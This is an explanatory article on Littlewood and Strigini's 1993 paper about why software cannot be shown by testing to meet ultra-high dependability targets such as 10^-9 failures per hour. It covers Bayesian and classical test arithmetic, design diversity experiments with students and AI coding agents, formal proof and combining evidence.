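# Littlewood and Strigini's 1993 paper on validating ultrahigh software dependability

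## What did the paper ask, and why did the question arise?

In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (1993), Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini concluded that engineers might build a system that relied on complex software and met the most extreme safety requirements, but would have no way to show that it met them until it had been in service for a very long time. Their main example was the aviation requirement of fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours (10^-9 per hour).

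Littlewood worked at the Centre for Software Reliability at City University, London, and Strigini at IEI-CNR, a research institute in Pisa. Their paper appeared in *Communications of the ACM*, the magazine of a society of computer scientists. They use "dependability" to cover reliability, safety, availability and similar qualities. They call a requirement "ultra-high" when it is far stricter than usual, but give no exact threshold.

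### Origins

The question arose with fly-by-wire airliners, in which the pilot's controls send signals to computers that move the control surfaces on the wings and tail. The Airbus A320, which entered service in 1988, worked this way for all its control surfaces in normal operation. Strigini recalled in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight* (2025), a set of workshop slides, that Littlewood had started asking about the safety claims for such aircraft in the 1980s. In its sales talk, Airbus put the probability of catastrophic failure at 10^-9 per flight, and Littlewood wanted to know how the company could present a requirement as a fact. In *Limits to Dependability Assurance*, a conference keynote, Littlewood (2007) also remembered a regulator who professed to believe that the A320's flight control system really was a 10^-9 system.

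In October 1990 a European research project called Predictably Dependable Computing Systems held a workshop on the problem at Orsay, near Paris. Littlewood and Strigini credited the discussions there, submitted their paper the same year and published it in November 1993. Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA had similar worries, and earlier in 1993 they published a paper on the infeasibility of measuring such failure rates. In a short retrospective, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini wrote that the immediate reason for their paper was the 10^-9 requirement for aircraft equipment. They also had little confidence in the usual way of dealing with that requirement. The industry had codified this approach in DO-178B, guidance on airborne software that sets no failure rates for software.

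### Specifying, achieving, validating

According to Littlewood and Strigini, buying a computer for a dangerous job involves three tasks: specifying how dependable it must be, building it to that standard, and validating it, which means gaining justified confidence that this particular product meets the standard.

The specification ideally comes from a risk analysis of the larger system. For a new industrial plant, analysts would model how accidents can happen, with the computer's failure probabilities as parameters, and work out how dependable the computer must be for the plant to meet its safety goal. Not every critical system is analysed this way. Military systems often have laxer safety requirements than civil ones, because the sophisticated technology that protects a crew from the enemy also makes faults more likely. A surgical robot replaces human work that is quite prone to failure,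 so even a moderately dependable robot might reduce the risk to patients.

The paper is mainly about validation. Its premise is that engineers who quantify other risks have no good reason to exempt software, and that anyone who sets a numerical requirement must rigorously demonstrate that the product meets it. In practice, a plant's safety figure depends on the figure for its computer, so nobody can demonstrate the plant's figure without demonstrating the computer's.

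The paper is about validating ultrahigh dependability rather than achieving it, and Littlewood and Strigini accepted that very reliable products containing complex software exist. The Bell telephone switches in the United States, for example, reportedly kept to a limit of three minutes' downtime a year until a large outage in January 1990. But the evidence for such a record comes from very many copies in service, and a regulator has no such evidence when deciding whether to let a new aircraft carry passengers.

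### Ways to state a requirement

Different systems need different measures of dependability. A failure rate (written λ), the expected number of failures per hour of operation, suits a system that continuously controls something dangerous, such as an aircraft. An emergency shutdown system for a nuclear reactor stands idle until something else goes wrong, so its natural measure is the probability of failure on demand, the chance that it fails when needed. If a job has a natural length, engineers can state the probability of completing the whole mission without a failure. For a telephone exchange or an airline booking system, the loss grows with the time out of service, so the requirement is usually stated as availability, the fraction of time the system is working.

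If the failure rate λ is constant, the probability of surviving a mission of t hours is e^(−λt), which is close to 1 − λt when λt is small. A system that fails at a rate of 10^-9 per hour therefore has about a 10^-8 chance of failing during a ten-hour flight.

Choosing a measure of dependability takes judgment. Safety-related failures of flight control are most likely at take-off and landing, so a rate per flight may make more sense than a rate per hour. In air traffic control, a single figure for unavailability can leave out what matters most, since frequent short outages are probably more dangerous than a rare long one, and some kinds of wrong output may be worse than either.

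Littlewood and Strigini gave three examples of ultrahigh requirements:

- Civil transport aircraft: fewer than 10^-9 catastrophic failure conditions per hour. At a constant rate, that is a mean time to failure of about 114,000 years.
- A key computer system in the planned US air traffic control system: unavailability below 10^-7. A year has about 31.5 million seconds, so this allows 3 seconds of downtime a year.
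- A safety-critical processor for urban trains: a probability of failure below 10^-12 per hour, or a mean time to failure of over 100 million years.

Plenty of critical software has much less demanding reliability requirements. For example, the software-based protection system of the Sizewell B nuclear power station in England had a requirement of 10^-3 failures per demand, according to Littlewood's *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* (2000).

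### Where the 10^-9 comes from

The aircraft figure started from accident statistics, as a passage quoted in the mailing-list thread *Difference between software reliability and astrology* explains. Historically, operational and airframe-related causes had produced about one serious accident per million flight hours, and failures in the aircraft's systems accounted for about a tenth of those. A new design should do no worse, which gives a limit of 10^-7 per hour for all its systems together. Littlewood added in the 2007 keynote that an aircraft has around 100 critical systems, so each is allowed about a hundredth of that limit, or 10^-9 per hour.

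The US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), first attached numbers of this kind to system failures in 1982. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (1988), the advisory circular that Littlewood and Strigini cited, defines a catastrophic failure condition as one that would prevent continued safe flight and landing. Such a condition has to be "extremely improbable", so unlikely that nobody expects it to occur in the entire operational life of all aircraft of one type. The FAA took this to mean a probability on the order of 10^-9 or less per flight hour. It kept the figure when it replaced the circular with a new *System Design and Analysis* (2024).

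However, the 1988 circular made an exception for software. The FAA reasoned that nobody could feasibly assess how many software errors, or what kinds, remain after development and testing, and it referred manufacturers to separate guidance on good development practice. Littlewood and Strigini thought this inconsistent. They argued that if the numerical requirement came from an analysis of tolerable risk, it has to cover every failure, including failures caused by design mistakes.

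A figure as small as 10^-9 can look absurd, and they met that suspicion with an example. Take a fleet of 1,000 aircraft with a 30-year lifetime, and one system on each that fails catastrophically at exactly the permitted rate. The probability of at least one such failure somewhere in the fleet is about 0.1. They did not state the flying time, but ten hours a day for each aircraft reproduces their result:

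- Flying time: 1,000 aircraft × 30 years × 365 days × 10 hours ≈ 1.1 × 10^8 hours
- Expected failures: 10^-9 × 1.1 × 10^8 ≈ 0.11
- Probability of at least one: 1 − e^(−0.11) ≈ 0.10

A one-in-ten chance of a catastrophe from one system is not an especially strict standard, and the aircraft carries many such systems. If there are 100 and each only just meets its limit, the same fleet would have about eleven catastrophic failures on average over its lifetime. A single system with a failure rate of 10^-7 would cause as many.

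Fleets have also grown. A contributor to the same thread put deliveries of the Boeing 737 at between 11,000 and 12,000. With 10,000 aircraft in the example instead of 1,000, the chance of at least one catastrophic failure from a single system at 10^-9 rises to about two in three. That is hard to reconcile with the expectation that no such failure will occur in the life of the aircraft type.

In *Software reliability (or whatever you would prefer to call it)*, a post to a mailing list on system safety, Littlewood (2015) called the debate about whether aviation needs precisely this number endless, but held that "you clearly need some dramatic number". Littlewood argued that if people fly more while the accident rate per hour stays constant, accidents will become more frequent, which the public will not accept. Each new aircraft therefore has to be safer than the current ones, which are already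 very safe.

### Design faults and wear

Engineers know how to achieve very low failure probabilities with parts that wear out or break. They collect statistics on how long components last, and they install several where one is not reliable enough. If three power supplies fail independently, each with a 10^-3 chance of failing in a given hour, the chance that all three fail in that hour is 10^-9.

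Software has no parts to wear out, so its failures come from design faults. These are mistakes in the specification, design or code that cause a failure whenever the triggering conditions occur. Installing more copies does not help, because every copy contains the same mistakes and copies that receive the same input will fail together.

Bridges and engines have design faults too, but their engineers have protections that software mostly lacks, such as precedent. Designers often use software to do things that nobody has done before, so they cannot draw much on earlier, successful designs. Fly-by-wire is a typical example, because manufacturers used it to add functions that the old mechanical controls lacked, such as some protection against pilot error. Littlewood (2005), in *Dependability Assessment of Software-based Systems*, remarked that software engineers routinely build things that would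 be unthinkable in any other technology, and that, unlike hardware designers, they are not restrained by the unreliability of extra parts.

Littlewood and Strigini also thought it particularly important that physical systems are mostly continuous and digital systems are not. In a continuous system, a small change in load makes a small change in behaviour. A beam that holds 40 tonnes in a test will hold 20 tonnes in use, so an engineer can build it stronger than necessary, test it under more stress than it will ever bear in use, and infer that it will be safe under ordinary stress. But a 16-bit counter can work perfectly up to 32,767 and then jump to −32,768 at the next step, so success on neighbouring inputs is weak evidence about the input in between. Software also usually has no equivalent of load, since it fails on specific and non-obvious combinations of events. Safety margins and stress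 tests therefore lose most of their value as evidence, though stress tests can still help programmers find bugs.

Some engineers suggested building the critical functions in hardware instead. Littlewood and Strigini replied that this usually doesn't solve the problem, because the difficulty comes from complexity. A thermostat with a bimetallic strip is easier to trust than one with a processor, but only because it is much simpler. If a function requires a complicated design, a circuit may be as hard to validate as a program. They granted that working in hardware might force designers to keep systems simple, though those systems would do less. But they saw a trend towards putting as much as possible into software and then using its flexibility to add features.

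### Why a deterministic program needs probability

Reliability engineers commonly call failures from physical causes "random" and failures from design faults "systematic". The term "systematic" has led some of them to reject the idea of a failure rate for software. A program that fails in certain circumstances will fail every time those circumstances recur exactly, so these engineers see nothing random in its failures.

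Littlewood answers in the 2015 post, which reuses a text some thirty years old, that the uncertainty comes from outside the program. Nobody knows which inputs the program will receive, or when one of them will make it fail. Suppose a flight control program fails on certain rare combinations of speed, altitude and pilot commands. Those combinations stay the same until someone changes the code, but weather, traffic and pilots determine when the aircraft encounters one. If that happens once in 10,000 hours on average, the program has a failure rate of 10^-4 per hour, even though every step it executes is determined.

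In his 2000 paper, Littlewood makes the same point by distinguishing how a fault turns into a failure from the sequence of failures that a user sees over time. The word "systematic" correctly describes the first but not the second, which is as uncertain for software as for hardware. In practice, even the first can look random, because some failures depend on conditions that are difficult to observe, such as what other programs on the same computer are doing at the time.

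On this view, software and hardware share the same measures, so an analyst can combine them into a figure for the whole system. It also means that a failure rate describes a program in a particular environment, never the program alone. Two users of the same operating system may see very different reliability because they do different things with it. In 1993 Littlewood and Strigini knew of no way to calculate a program's reliability under one pattern of use from tests under another.

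## Why can testing not show a failure rate of 10^-9 per hour?

The most direct way to measure a program's failure rate is operational testing, which means running the program on inputs that statistically represent real use and recording when it fails. Littlewood and Strigini considered tests in which the program fails from time to time and programmers repair it after each failure, and tests in which it never fails. In either case, a manufacturer could not test for long enough to support a claim of 10^-9 failures per hour.

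### Reliability growth

Programs usually become more reliable during testing, because programmers fix the design fault behind each failure. Statistical models called reliability growth models use the times between failures to estimate how reliable a program is now and how it will improve. By 1993 these models often gave accurate predictions at modest levels of reliability. No single model suited every program, but analysts could learn which to trust for a given program by checking how well several of them had predicted its failures.

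Littlewood and Strigini applied one of these models to failures recorded during the testing of a command and control system. Four of their ten rows are enough to see the pattern:

| Failures so far | Total testing time | Estimated mean time to next failure | Testing time ÷ mean time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 6,380 | 288.8 | 22 |
| 70 | 16,186 | 437.5 | 37 |
| 100 | 42,015 | 776.3 | 54 |
| 130 | 74,364 | 1,054.1 | 70 |

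Between the 40th and the 130th failure, the testing time grew almost twelvefold, while the mean time to failure grew less than fourfold. Even if the ratio in the last column stopped rising at 70, reaching a mean time to failure of 10^9 hours would take 7 × 10^10 hours of testing, or about eight million years.

Littlewood and Strigini acknowledged that this was one program and one model, but they had seen the same diminishing returns consistently in their other work. Their explanation is that a program starts with a finite number of faults, some of which cause failures much more often than others. The faults that cause failures most often tend to show up first, so programmers remove them first. The remaining faults cause failures less often, so they take longer to find, and fixing each one reduces the failure rate by less.

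The best evidence for this came from data on large IBM systems that E. N. Adams published in 1984. About a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of execution, or about 2 × 10^-8 times per hour. A single such fault, if its effect were catastrophic, would produce a failure rate about twenty times the aviation limit. Testers running one copy of the software would expect to wait about 5,000 years to see it. At the other end of the distribution, Linger's *Cleanroom Software Engineering for Zero-Defect Software* reports that fewer than 3% of the errors in large systems caused nearly two-thirds of the reported failures.

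Repairs can also go wrong, but most growth models assume that every fix works or average out the occasional setback. Littlewood and Strigini thought this unacceptable for a safety-critical program, because there is no limit to how much damage a bad fix can do. To be confident that the program is at least as reliable as before the last failure, an assessor has to be confident that the fix added no new fault. The only way they saw to get that confidence was to run the repaired program for a long time without a failure.

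Butler and Finelli reached the same conclusion about growth models in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They took data from an earlier experiment on six programs and assumed, generously, that the trend in each would continue to the required level. The target was a 10^-9 chance of failure in a ten-hour mission, for a system that handles ten inputs a second. One program would reach it after 23 bugs were removed, but finding the 23rd would take about 340,000 years. Across the six programs, finding the last bug would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

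### Inference from failure-free testing

Suppose instead that the programmers leave the program alone, and it runs for t₀ hours without failing. This is the best result that testing can produce. What it justifies depends partly on what the assessor believed beforehand, so Littlewood and Strigini used Bayes' theorem, which turns a prior belief (held before seeing the evidence) into a posterior belief (held afterwards). The derivation has four steps:

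1. With a constant failure rate λ, the chance that the time T to the next failure exceeds t hours is e^(−λt), as before.
2. The assessor does not know λ and describes it with a probability distribution. Littlewood and Strigini chose the gamma distribution Gam(a, b), whose density is proportional to λ^(a−1) e^(−bλ). Its mean is a/b, so an assessor with this prior reasons roughly as if they had already seen a failures in b hours.
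3. The probability of t₀ hours without a failure is e^(−λt₀). Multiplying the prior by this gives a density proportional to λ^(a−1) e^(−(b+t₀)λ), which is another gamma distribution, Gam(a, b + t₀).
4. Averaging e^(−λt) over this posterior gives the probability of surviving another t hours:

P(T > t | no failure in t₀) = ((b + t₀) / (b + t₀ + t))^a

What if the assessor has no prior belief to contribute? The natural choice is to make a and b as small as possible, but after zero failures this does not give a usable probability distribution. Littlewood and Strigini therefore used a flat prior, which treats all values of λ as equally likely. The formula then reduces to:

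P(T > t | no failure in t₀) = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

A program that has run for t₀ hours without failing has an even chance of running for another t₀ hours without failing. After 1,000 failure-free hours, it has an even chance of lasting another 1,000 hours and about one chance in a thousand of lasting another million. To show that a program has an even chance of surviving 10^9 hours, testers would need to run it for 10^9 hours without a failure, which is about 114,000 years.

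A flat prior is "rather unrealistic", as Littlewood and Strigini admitted, since it gives as much weight to absurdly high failure rates as to low ones. An assessor who knows that a competent team built the program will start with more confidence than that. They therefore asked how much confidence the assessor would need. In their example the requirement is a median time to failure of 10^6 hours, a thousand times less than in the previous calculation, and the program has passed 10^3 hours of testing. The prior has to satisfy:

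1/2 = ((b + 10^3) / (b + 10^3 + 10^6))^a

One solution is a = 0.11 and b = 837.2. With those values, the assessor gave the program a 0.458 probability of surviving 10^6 hours before the test began, and the thousand hours of testing raised it only to 0.5. With a = 0.50 and b = 332,333, the probability before testing is 0.499, so the test barely changes it. Littlewood and Strigini concluded that anyone who believes in a 10^6-hour system after 10^3 hours of testing must have believed in it from the start.

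That claim is slightly too strong, because their equation has solutions with lower prior probabilities if a is close to its minimum of about 0.1003. With a = 0.1004 and b = 4.9, the prior probability of surviving 10^6 hours is only 0.29. This assessor also expected a 41% chance of failure during the test itself, so passing it was informative. But someone still has to justify a prior belief of nearly one in three that a new program will run for 114 years without failing, and the test result cannot be used to justify it.

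### How long the tests would take

Classical statistics leads to the same conclusion as the Bayesian method. The probability that a program with failure rate λ runs for time t without failing is e^(−λt). This falls to 5% when t is about 3/λ and to 1% when t is about 4.6/λ, so failure-free tests of those lengths give 95% and 99% confidence that the true rate is no worse than λ. For a rate of 10^-9 per hour, the tests would take 3 × 10^9 and 4.6 × 10^9 hours, or roughly 340,000 and 525,000 years. In *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, Daniels and Tudor (2022) reproduce the same figures from an annex to IEC 61508, a general international standard for safety-related electronic systems. They add that the count restarts after a failure, and also after a change to the software unless someone can show that the earlier results still apply.

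Butler and Finelli calculated how long testers would have to wait to see failures in a system that just met their target. The target amounts to a mean time to failure of about 10^10 hours, ten times stricter than 10^-9 per hour.

| Copies on test | Expected time to first failure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,141,550 years |
| 10 | 114,155 years |
| 100 | 11,415 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

One failure is too little evidence to judge a system by. To limit the risk of rejecting a good system to 5% and the risk of accepting one ten times worse to 1%, testers must wait for three failures, which takes 342 years even with 10,000 copies running at once. Butler and Finelli thought that testers could rarely afford more than ten copies of such equipment.

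Running copies of the software in parallel shortens the calendar time but doesn't reduce the total hours of operation required. The largest parallel test available is an airline fleet. If 10,000 aircraft carrying passengers each fly ten hours a day, they need about 82 years to log 3 × 10^9 hours.

Test hours on different copies may also not be interchangeable. Daniels and Tudor object that running a million copies for an hour each gives no confidence that the software will run for two hours. Ladkin (2022), in *Evaluating Software Execution as a Bernoulli Process*, replies that a million trials on one copy and one trial on each of a million copies are the same experiment in every respect that matters. Ladkin is right when each trial starts from the same state and covers the whole task. But if the software runs continuously and a fault needs two hours of accumulated data to take effect, one-hour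 runs will never reveal it. Parallel tests of aircraft software would have to cover complete flights, or longer periods if the computers keep data from one flight to the next.

Some systems can be tested faster than real time. Butler and Finelli calculated that a system that receives one input a day, and can be tested at a tenth of a second per input, would need only about 1.3 years of testing. A flight control system handles ten or more inputs a second, so there is little idle time to skip. Computers have since become much faster and cheaper, and Littlewood and Strigini accepted in 2011 that very extensive testing on emulators had become feasible. They warned that the main doubt would then be about the test equipment, including the "oracle", the mechanism that decides whether each output is correct. If the oracle misses a certain kind of dangerous output, even a billion simulated hours of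 testing will not reveal it.

### Is the failure rate constant?

All these calculations assume that the chance of failure stays the same throughout the test and afterwards. Daniels and Tudor attack this assumption. Their target is the Bernoulli process, the standard model for systems that respond to separate demands, in which each demand has the same probability of failure regardless of what happened before. They call its use for software "fundamentally flawed" and give several counterexamples:

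- **Stored state.** A program adds one to a 16-bit counter every time it runs and gives a wrong output when the counter wraps round to zero. It succeeds 65,535 times and fails the next time.
- **Dates.** A program mishandles 29 February. If it starts on 1 March 2016, it runs for 35,040 hours without a failure and then fails on 29 February 2020.
- **Changing environments.** The Ariane 5 rocket was lost after its designers reused software from Ariane 4, because a small change in operating conditions had a catastrophic effect on its behaviour.

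They accept that the model may suit a simple interlock that stores nothing, but think it usually leads to too much confidence in testing.

Ladkin answers that the examples break the rules for using the model. An assessor first has to define each trial as having a known starting state, a triggering input and a definite outcome. If the engineers reset the memory before every trial, the counter never reaches its limit. In the leap-year case, the date is an input to the program, and the test included no date of the kind that makes it fail, so it gave no grounds for confidence about such dates.

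In *A Critical Response to a Recent Paper by Daniels and Tudor* (2022), Littlewood and Strigini likewise call a test that leaves out relevant dates a textbook mistake. They agree that the Bernoulli model does not always fit, and point to a large literature on models that relax its assumptions. They defend the Bernoulli model for reactor protection systems, where demands may come a year apart and one outcome is unlikely to affect the next.

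The replies are logically sound, but in practice engineers do not always know what their program's inputs are. Ladkin himself describes an experiment in the North Sea in which jamming the satellite navigation signals also stopped a ship's radar. The manufacturer had said that the radar did not use those signals, but one small component depended on them for timing. A tester who trusted the manufacturer would have left those signals out of the tests.

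Daniels and Tudor agree that testing cannot demonstrate a failure rate of 10^-9 per hour, and cite both 1993 papers in support. Butler and Finelli had already noted that a failure probability that varies with time would require even more testing than a constant one, because testers would have to estimate it separately for each stage of a mission.

Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, quantified doubt about whether tests are independent, using a model in which the result of one test can influence the next. Their assessor wants to know whether the probability of failure on demand is below 10^-4, and assigns a 5% probability to successes and failures coming in clusters. Salako and Zhao calculated the lowest confidence consistent with the assessor's stated beliefs, a technique called conservative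 Bayesian inference.

At first, the sceptic's confidence is close to that of an assessor who assumes the tests are independent. As failure-free tests accumulate, the assessor's confidence rises towards certainty, while the sceptic's rises more slowly, peaks and then falls towards zero. This happens because, under the strongest clustering, a system passes either every test or none. If its probability of failure is slightly worse than 10^-4, it has almost a 0.9999 chance of passing all the tests, whether there are ten or ten million. An extremely long run of successes therefore starts to look like a sign that the tests are clustered, perhaps because they were all too easy or because the oracle missed the failures.

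Salako and Zhao conclude that, in the worst case, assuming independence can make an assessment "extremely optimistic". Their preliminary results suggest that assessments with and without this assumption are much closer if the assessor also gives some probability to the software having no faults.

### Sizewell B

Testing works for more modest requirements, such as the 10^-3 failures per demand set for Sizewell B's software-based primary protection system. By the classical formula, 99% confidence in that figure requires about 4,600 failure-free demands. Bishop and Povyakalo report in *A conservative confidence bound for the probability of failure on demand* (2020) that testers ran 5,000 simulated demands on the final version. Littlewood and Strigini wrote in 2022 that statistical testing had eventually demonstrated the requirement with high confidence.

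A reactor protection system suits this kind of test unusually well. Engineers can list the events that would call on it, such as a pump failure or a loss of coolant, and simulate them in realistic proportions. Operators reset the system after each shutdown, so every demand starts from the same state. Testers can also judge each result easily, because the right response to each simulated event is to shut the reactor down. And since the system does nothing of interest between demands, they can skip the waiting and run thousands of demands in a reasonable period.

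The requirement could be this modest because the station had a hardwired secondary system as well as the software. The secondary system had a target of 10^-4, according to Salako and Zhao. In their 2011 retrospective, Littlewood and Strigini cited a requirement of 10^-7 for the whole Sizewell B protection system, which equals the product of the two targets. The 5,000 tests supported the 10^-3 target for the primary system but did not demonstrate the 10^-7 for the whole. Multiplying the two targets is valid only if the two systems fail independently.

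Littlewood chaired a study group on nuclear safety. Its report, *The use of computers in safety-critical applications* (Littlewood, Bainbridge and Bloomfield, 1998), called the reliability levels that could be demonstrated for software at the time "quite modest" and advised that safety cases should not depend on anything higher. Later writers often credited the 1993 paper with a fixed limit of 10^-4 or 10^-5 per demand, which Littlewood and Strigini denied in 2011. They had shown how much failure-free operation is needed to support a given claim at a given level of confidence, and left readers to judge whether that much testing was practical.

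## Why does other evidence not close the gap?

If testing supports only modest claims, an assessor needs other evidence to justify stronger ones. Littlewood and Strigini considered the developers' track record, diverse versions of the program, mathematical proof, gradual improvement, and combinations of these. They found that each helps, but not nearly enough to justify a claim of 10^-9.

### Development process

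Engineers trust a new product more if its makers have used the same methods successfully before. Littlewood and Strigini treated this as a statistical question, asking how likely a method's next product is to meet its ultrahigh dependability requirement if all n of its previous products met theirs.

They assumed that every project has the same unknown probability p of success, independently of the others, and that the assessor starts out regarding all values of p as equally likely. The probability of n successes in a row is then the average of p^n, which is 1/(n + 1). For n + 1 successes in a row it is 1/(n + 2). Dividing 1/(n + 2) by 1/(n + 1) gives the chance of another success after n successes:

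P(next project succeeds | n successes in n projects) = (n + 1) / (n + 2)

If a development method has succeeded in all ten of its past projects, the next product has an 11/12 chance of meeting its requirement and a 1 in 12 chance of missing it. Reducing the chance of a miss to 1 in 1,000 would take 998 successes and no failures. Even ten successes are hard to establish, because a product counts as a success only after it has run long enough to show that it met its requirement. Littlewood and Strigini noted that most development methods had little quantitative evidence of such success.

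An assessor could start with more faith in the method. The paper describes this as a prior belief that p is "very small", which makes sense only if p stands for the chance of failure. As with testing, one more success adds almost nothing to the confidence such an assessor already had. Littlewood and Strigini did not think such a belief was usually justified, since people had often made strong claims for software methods on little evidence.

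The formula also assumes that the new project resembles the old ones. Littlewood and Strigini knew of no convincing measure of similarity between software products, the processes that produce them or the problems they solve. Without one, it is hard to judge whether, or how closely, building an automatic landing system resembles building a fly-by-wire system.

### Design diversity

Design diversity is the software equivalent of installing spare hardware components. Separate teams each write a version of a program from the same specification, the versions run side by side, and the system uses the answer that most of them give.

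Butler and Finelli (1991), in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, calculated how much voting among three versions depends on the versions failing independently. In their example, each version runs once a second and has a 10^-6 chance of error per run. The vote goes wrong only if at least two versions are wrong together. If the versions fail independently, the chance of this is about 3 × (10^-6)² = 3 × 10^-12 per run, or about 10^-8 per hour. Without independence, the hourly chance could be anywhere from zero to about 10^-2.

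Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested the assumption. They had 27 students at two American universities each write a program for a simple anti-missile system, which had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. After each program had passed 200 random tests, Knight and Leveson ran all 27 on the same million inputs. Twenty-three programs gave correct results more than 99.9% of the time, including six that never failed. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two of those. If the failures had been independent, only about 127 inputs would have made two or more programs fail, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026).

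About half of the faults involved two or more programs. For example, more than one student forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees, as well as when it is 0. Knight and Leveson concluded that a system of several versions may be less reliable than the assumption of independence predicts, but not that voting is useless. They also warned that their result might not extend to other applications.

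Even teams that never communicate can fail together, because some inputs are hard for everyone. Let θ(x) be the probability that a version written by a randomly chosen team fails on input x. Two separately written versions both fail on x with probability θ(x)². Averaging over all inputs gives:

P(both fail) = (mean of θ)² + variance of θ

The variance is zero only if all inputs are equally hard. Suppose that 1% of inputs are hard, that each version has a 10% chance of failing on each of them, and that no version fails on the rest. One version then fails on 1 input in 1,000 on average. Two versions fail together on 1 input in 10,000, a hundred times as often as they would if their failures were independent.

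The variance is hard to estimate for a real system, as *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* points out, so the model explains the dependence but does not quantify it. In *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, Littlewood and Miller (1989) extended the model to teams that deliberately use different methods. If the inputs that are hard with one method are easy with another, the versions could in theory fail together even less often than if they failed independently.

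Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the 1986 experiment with AI coding agents instead of students. They used 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 resulting programs passed the 200 tests.

| | Students (1986) | AI agents (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Programs tested | 27 | 48 |
| Programs that never failed | 6 | 27 |
| Inputs with two or more failures, if independent | about 127 | about 115 |
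| Inputs with two or more failures, observed | 1,255 | 429 |

The agents' most common shared mistake was to calculate the circle through three points when the task needed the smallest circle that contains them. Agents from different companies made this mistake in all three languages.

Voting still helped. On average, a single program failed on 387 of the million inputs and a group of three failed on 131. If the programs had failed independently, the average for a group of three would have been about 0.3. Les Hatton's earlier analysis of the 1986 data, which Daniels and Tudor cite, found that voting among three versions improved reliability by a factor of 5 to 9. That improvement could turn a demonstrated 10^-4 into roughly 10^-5, which is still about 10,000 times 10^-9.

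A manufacturer would struggle to show by testing that its own versions fail independently. Butler and Finelli gave an example in which each version fails at a rate of 10^-5 per hour, and two fail together at a rate of 10^-7 per hour. Testers could run the system for 100 years and would most likely never see two versions fail together. They might then assume independence and claim a failure rate of 3 × 10^-10 per hour, which is more than 300 times too optimistic. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini reviewed the field in *Modelling software design diversity* (2001) and found clear evidence that diversity increases reliability, but no agreement on how much. It also remained difficult to work out how reliable any particular system was.

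### Proof

A proof can cover every possible input, which no test can do. Engineers can use one to show that a design has a certain property or that the finished code agrees with a formal specification. Littlewood and Strigini objected that proofs can contain errors, and that someone who finds one still knows nothing about the program's failure rate. The more fundamental problem, in their view, was that a proof applies to a formal description of the product and its surroundings, which may not match reality.

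Littlewood and Strigini expected better techniques to greatly reduce the problem of errors in proofs, and this has happened. In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) proved properties of xv6, a small teaching operating system with a kernel of 6,657 lines of code. They produced the proof, which runs to about 1.6 million lines, in 102 days with extensive help from AI agents. A proof-checking program verified every step, so nobody had to read the proof for mistakes. It applies to the bytes of the compiled program, so they did not have to trust the compiler either.

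A formal description can still differ from the real system. While working on the proof, Kaashoek and Zeldovich found 11 bugs in the kernel and one in the standard mathematical model of the processor. They fixed the model, but if it contains another such error, their proof, though valid, is about a machine that differs from the real one. Their theorem also limits what the system may output without guaranteeing that it will output anything, so a flight control program that froze could satisfy a theorem of this kind.

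In 1993 Littlewood and Strigini wrote that high-level languages could reduce coding errors in small safety-critical systems but made engineers more dependent on the compiler. *Certified Compilation in the TELEPERM XS Nuclear Safety I&C Platform* (Berard and Kreckel, 2026) describes how the nuclear company Framatome now uses CompCert, a compiler with a machine-checked proof that its translations preserve the meaning of a program. The proof does not cover all of CompCert, and Berard and Kreckel replaced one of the unproven parts, a routine for copying memory, with mostly proven code. They still wrote that verifying the translation "does not and will not obsolete" comprehensive validation of the whole system. Even a perfect compiler will reproduce an engineer's mistake in the specification, such as the wrong response to a loss of coolant.

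Daniels and Tudor are more optimistic and regard formal methods as the only available way to predict accurately what software will do before it runs. They cite a 2018 trial in which researchers planted 48 errors in the requirements and designs of six automotive functions. Human reviewers, a commercial tool and a formal tool made by Tudor's company each found all 48. The formal tool also found a 49th that nobody had planted, and it was 60–80% faster. The trial is good evidence that the tool saves time but weak evidence of reliability, since finding 48 errors out of 48 gives 95% confidence only that the tool misses fewer than about 6% of such errors.

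Littlewood and Strigini thought that proofs might one day give "practically complete" assurance for small, well-understood problems. In 1993 they knew of no problems for which proofs gave this assurance, and could not foresee whether there would ever be many.

### Stepwise improvement

Manufacturers of physical products often build trust in a design by changing it a little at a time. They redesign the weakest part, test it, and leave the new model in service long enough to collect a convincing record. But this method is not always safe, even for physical products, because strengthening one part of a structure can shift strain to another part that was not designed to bear it.

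Software makes this worse because a small change can affect distant parts of a program. Littlewood and Strigini cited evidence from large systems that reliability eventually stops improving, at which point a fix is as likely to do harm as good. They recommended keeping critical functions physically separate and their interactions simple, but aircraft makers were planning to move all their software onto a few large computers.

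### Combining the evidence

An assessor usually has several kinds of evidence, such as the developer's good record and a long test without failures. In principle, the assessor can combine them with Bayes' theorem, using the belief justified by the developer's record as the prior for the test. Littlewood and Strigini expected the combined evidence to be better than either kind alone, but not dramatically better.

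Littlewood and Strigini gave no numbers, so the ones in this example are illustrative. Suppose a method has succeeded ten times out of ten, which gives the new system an 11/12 chance of having met its target of 10^-9 failures per hour. Assume that if it missed the target, its failure rate is 10^-4 per hour. The system then runs for 1,000 hours without failing.

- Chance of passing the test at a rate of 10^-9: e^(−0.000001) ≈ 1
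- Chance of passing at a rate of 10^-4: e^(−0.1) ≈ 0.905
- Probability that the system is bad, before the test: 1/12 ≈ 0.083
- Probability that it is bad, after the test: (0.083 × 0.905) / (0.083 × 0.905 + 0.917) ≈ 0.076
- Expected failure rate after the test: 0.076 × 10^-4 ≈ 7.6 × 10^-6 per hour

The test barely reduces the doubt, because a bad system would probably have passed it too. The expected failure rate is still about 7,600 times the target, and almost all of it comes from the small chance that the system is bad.

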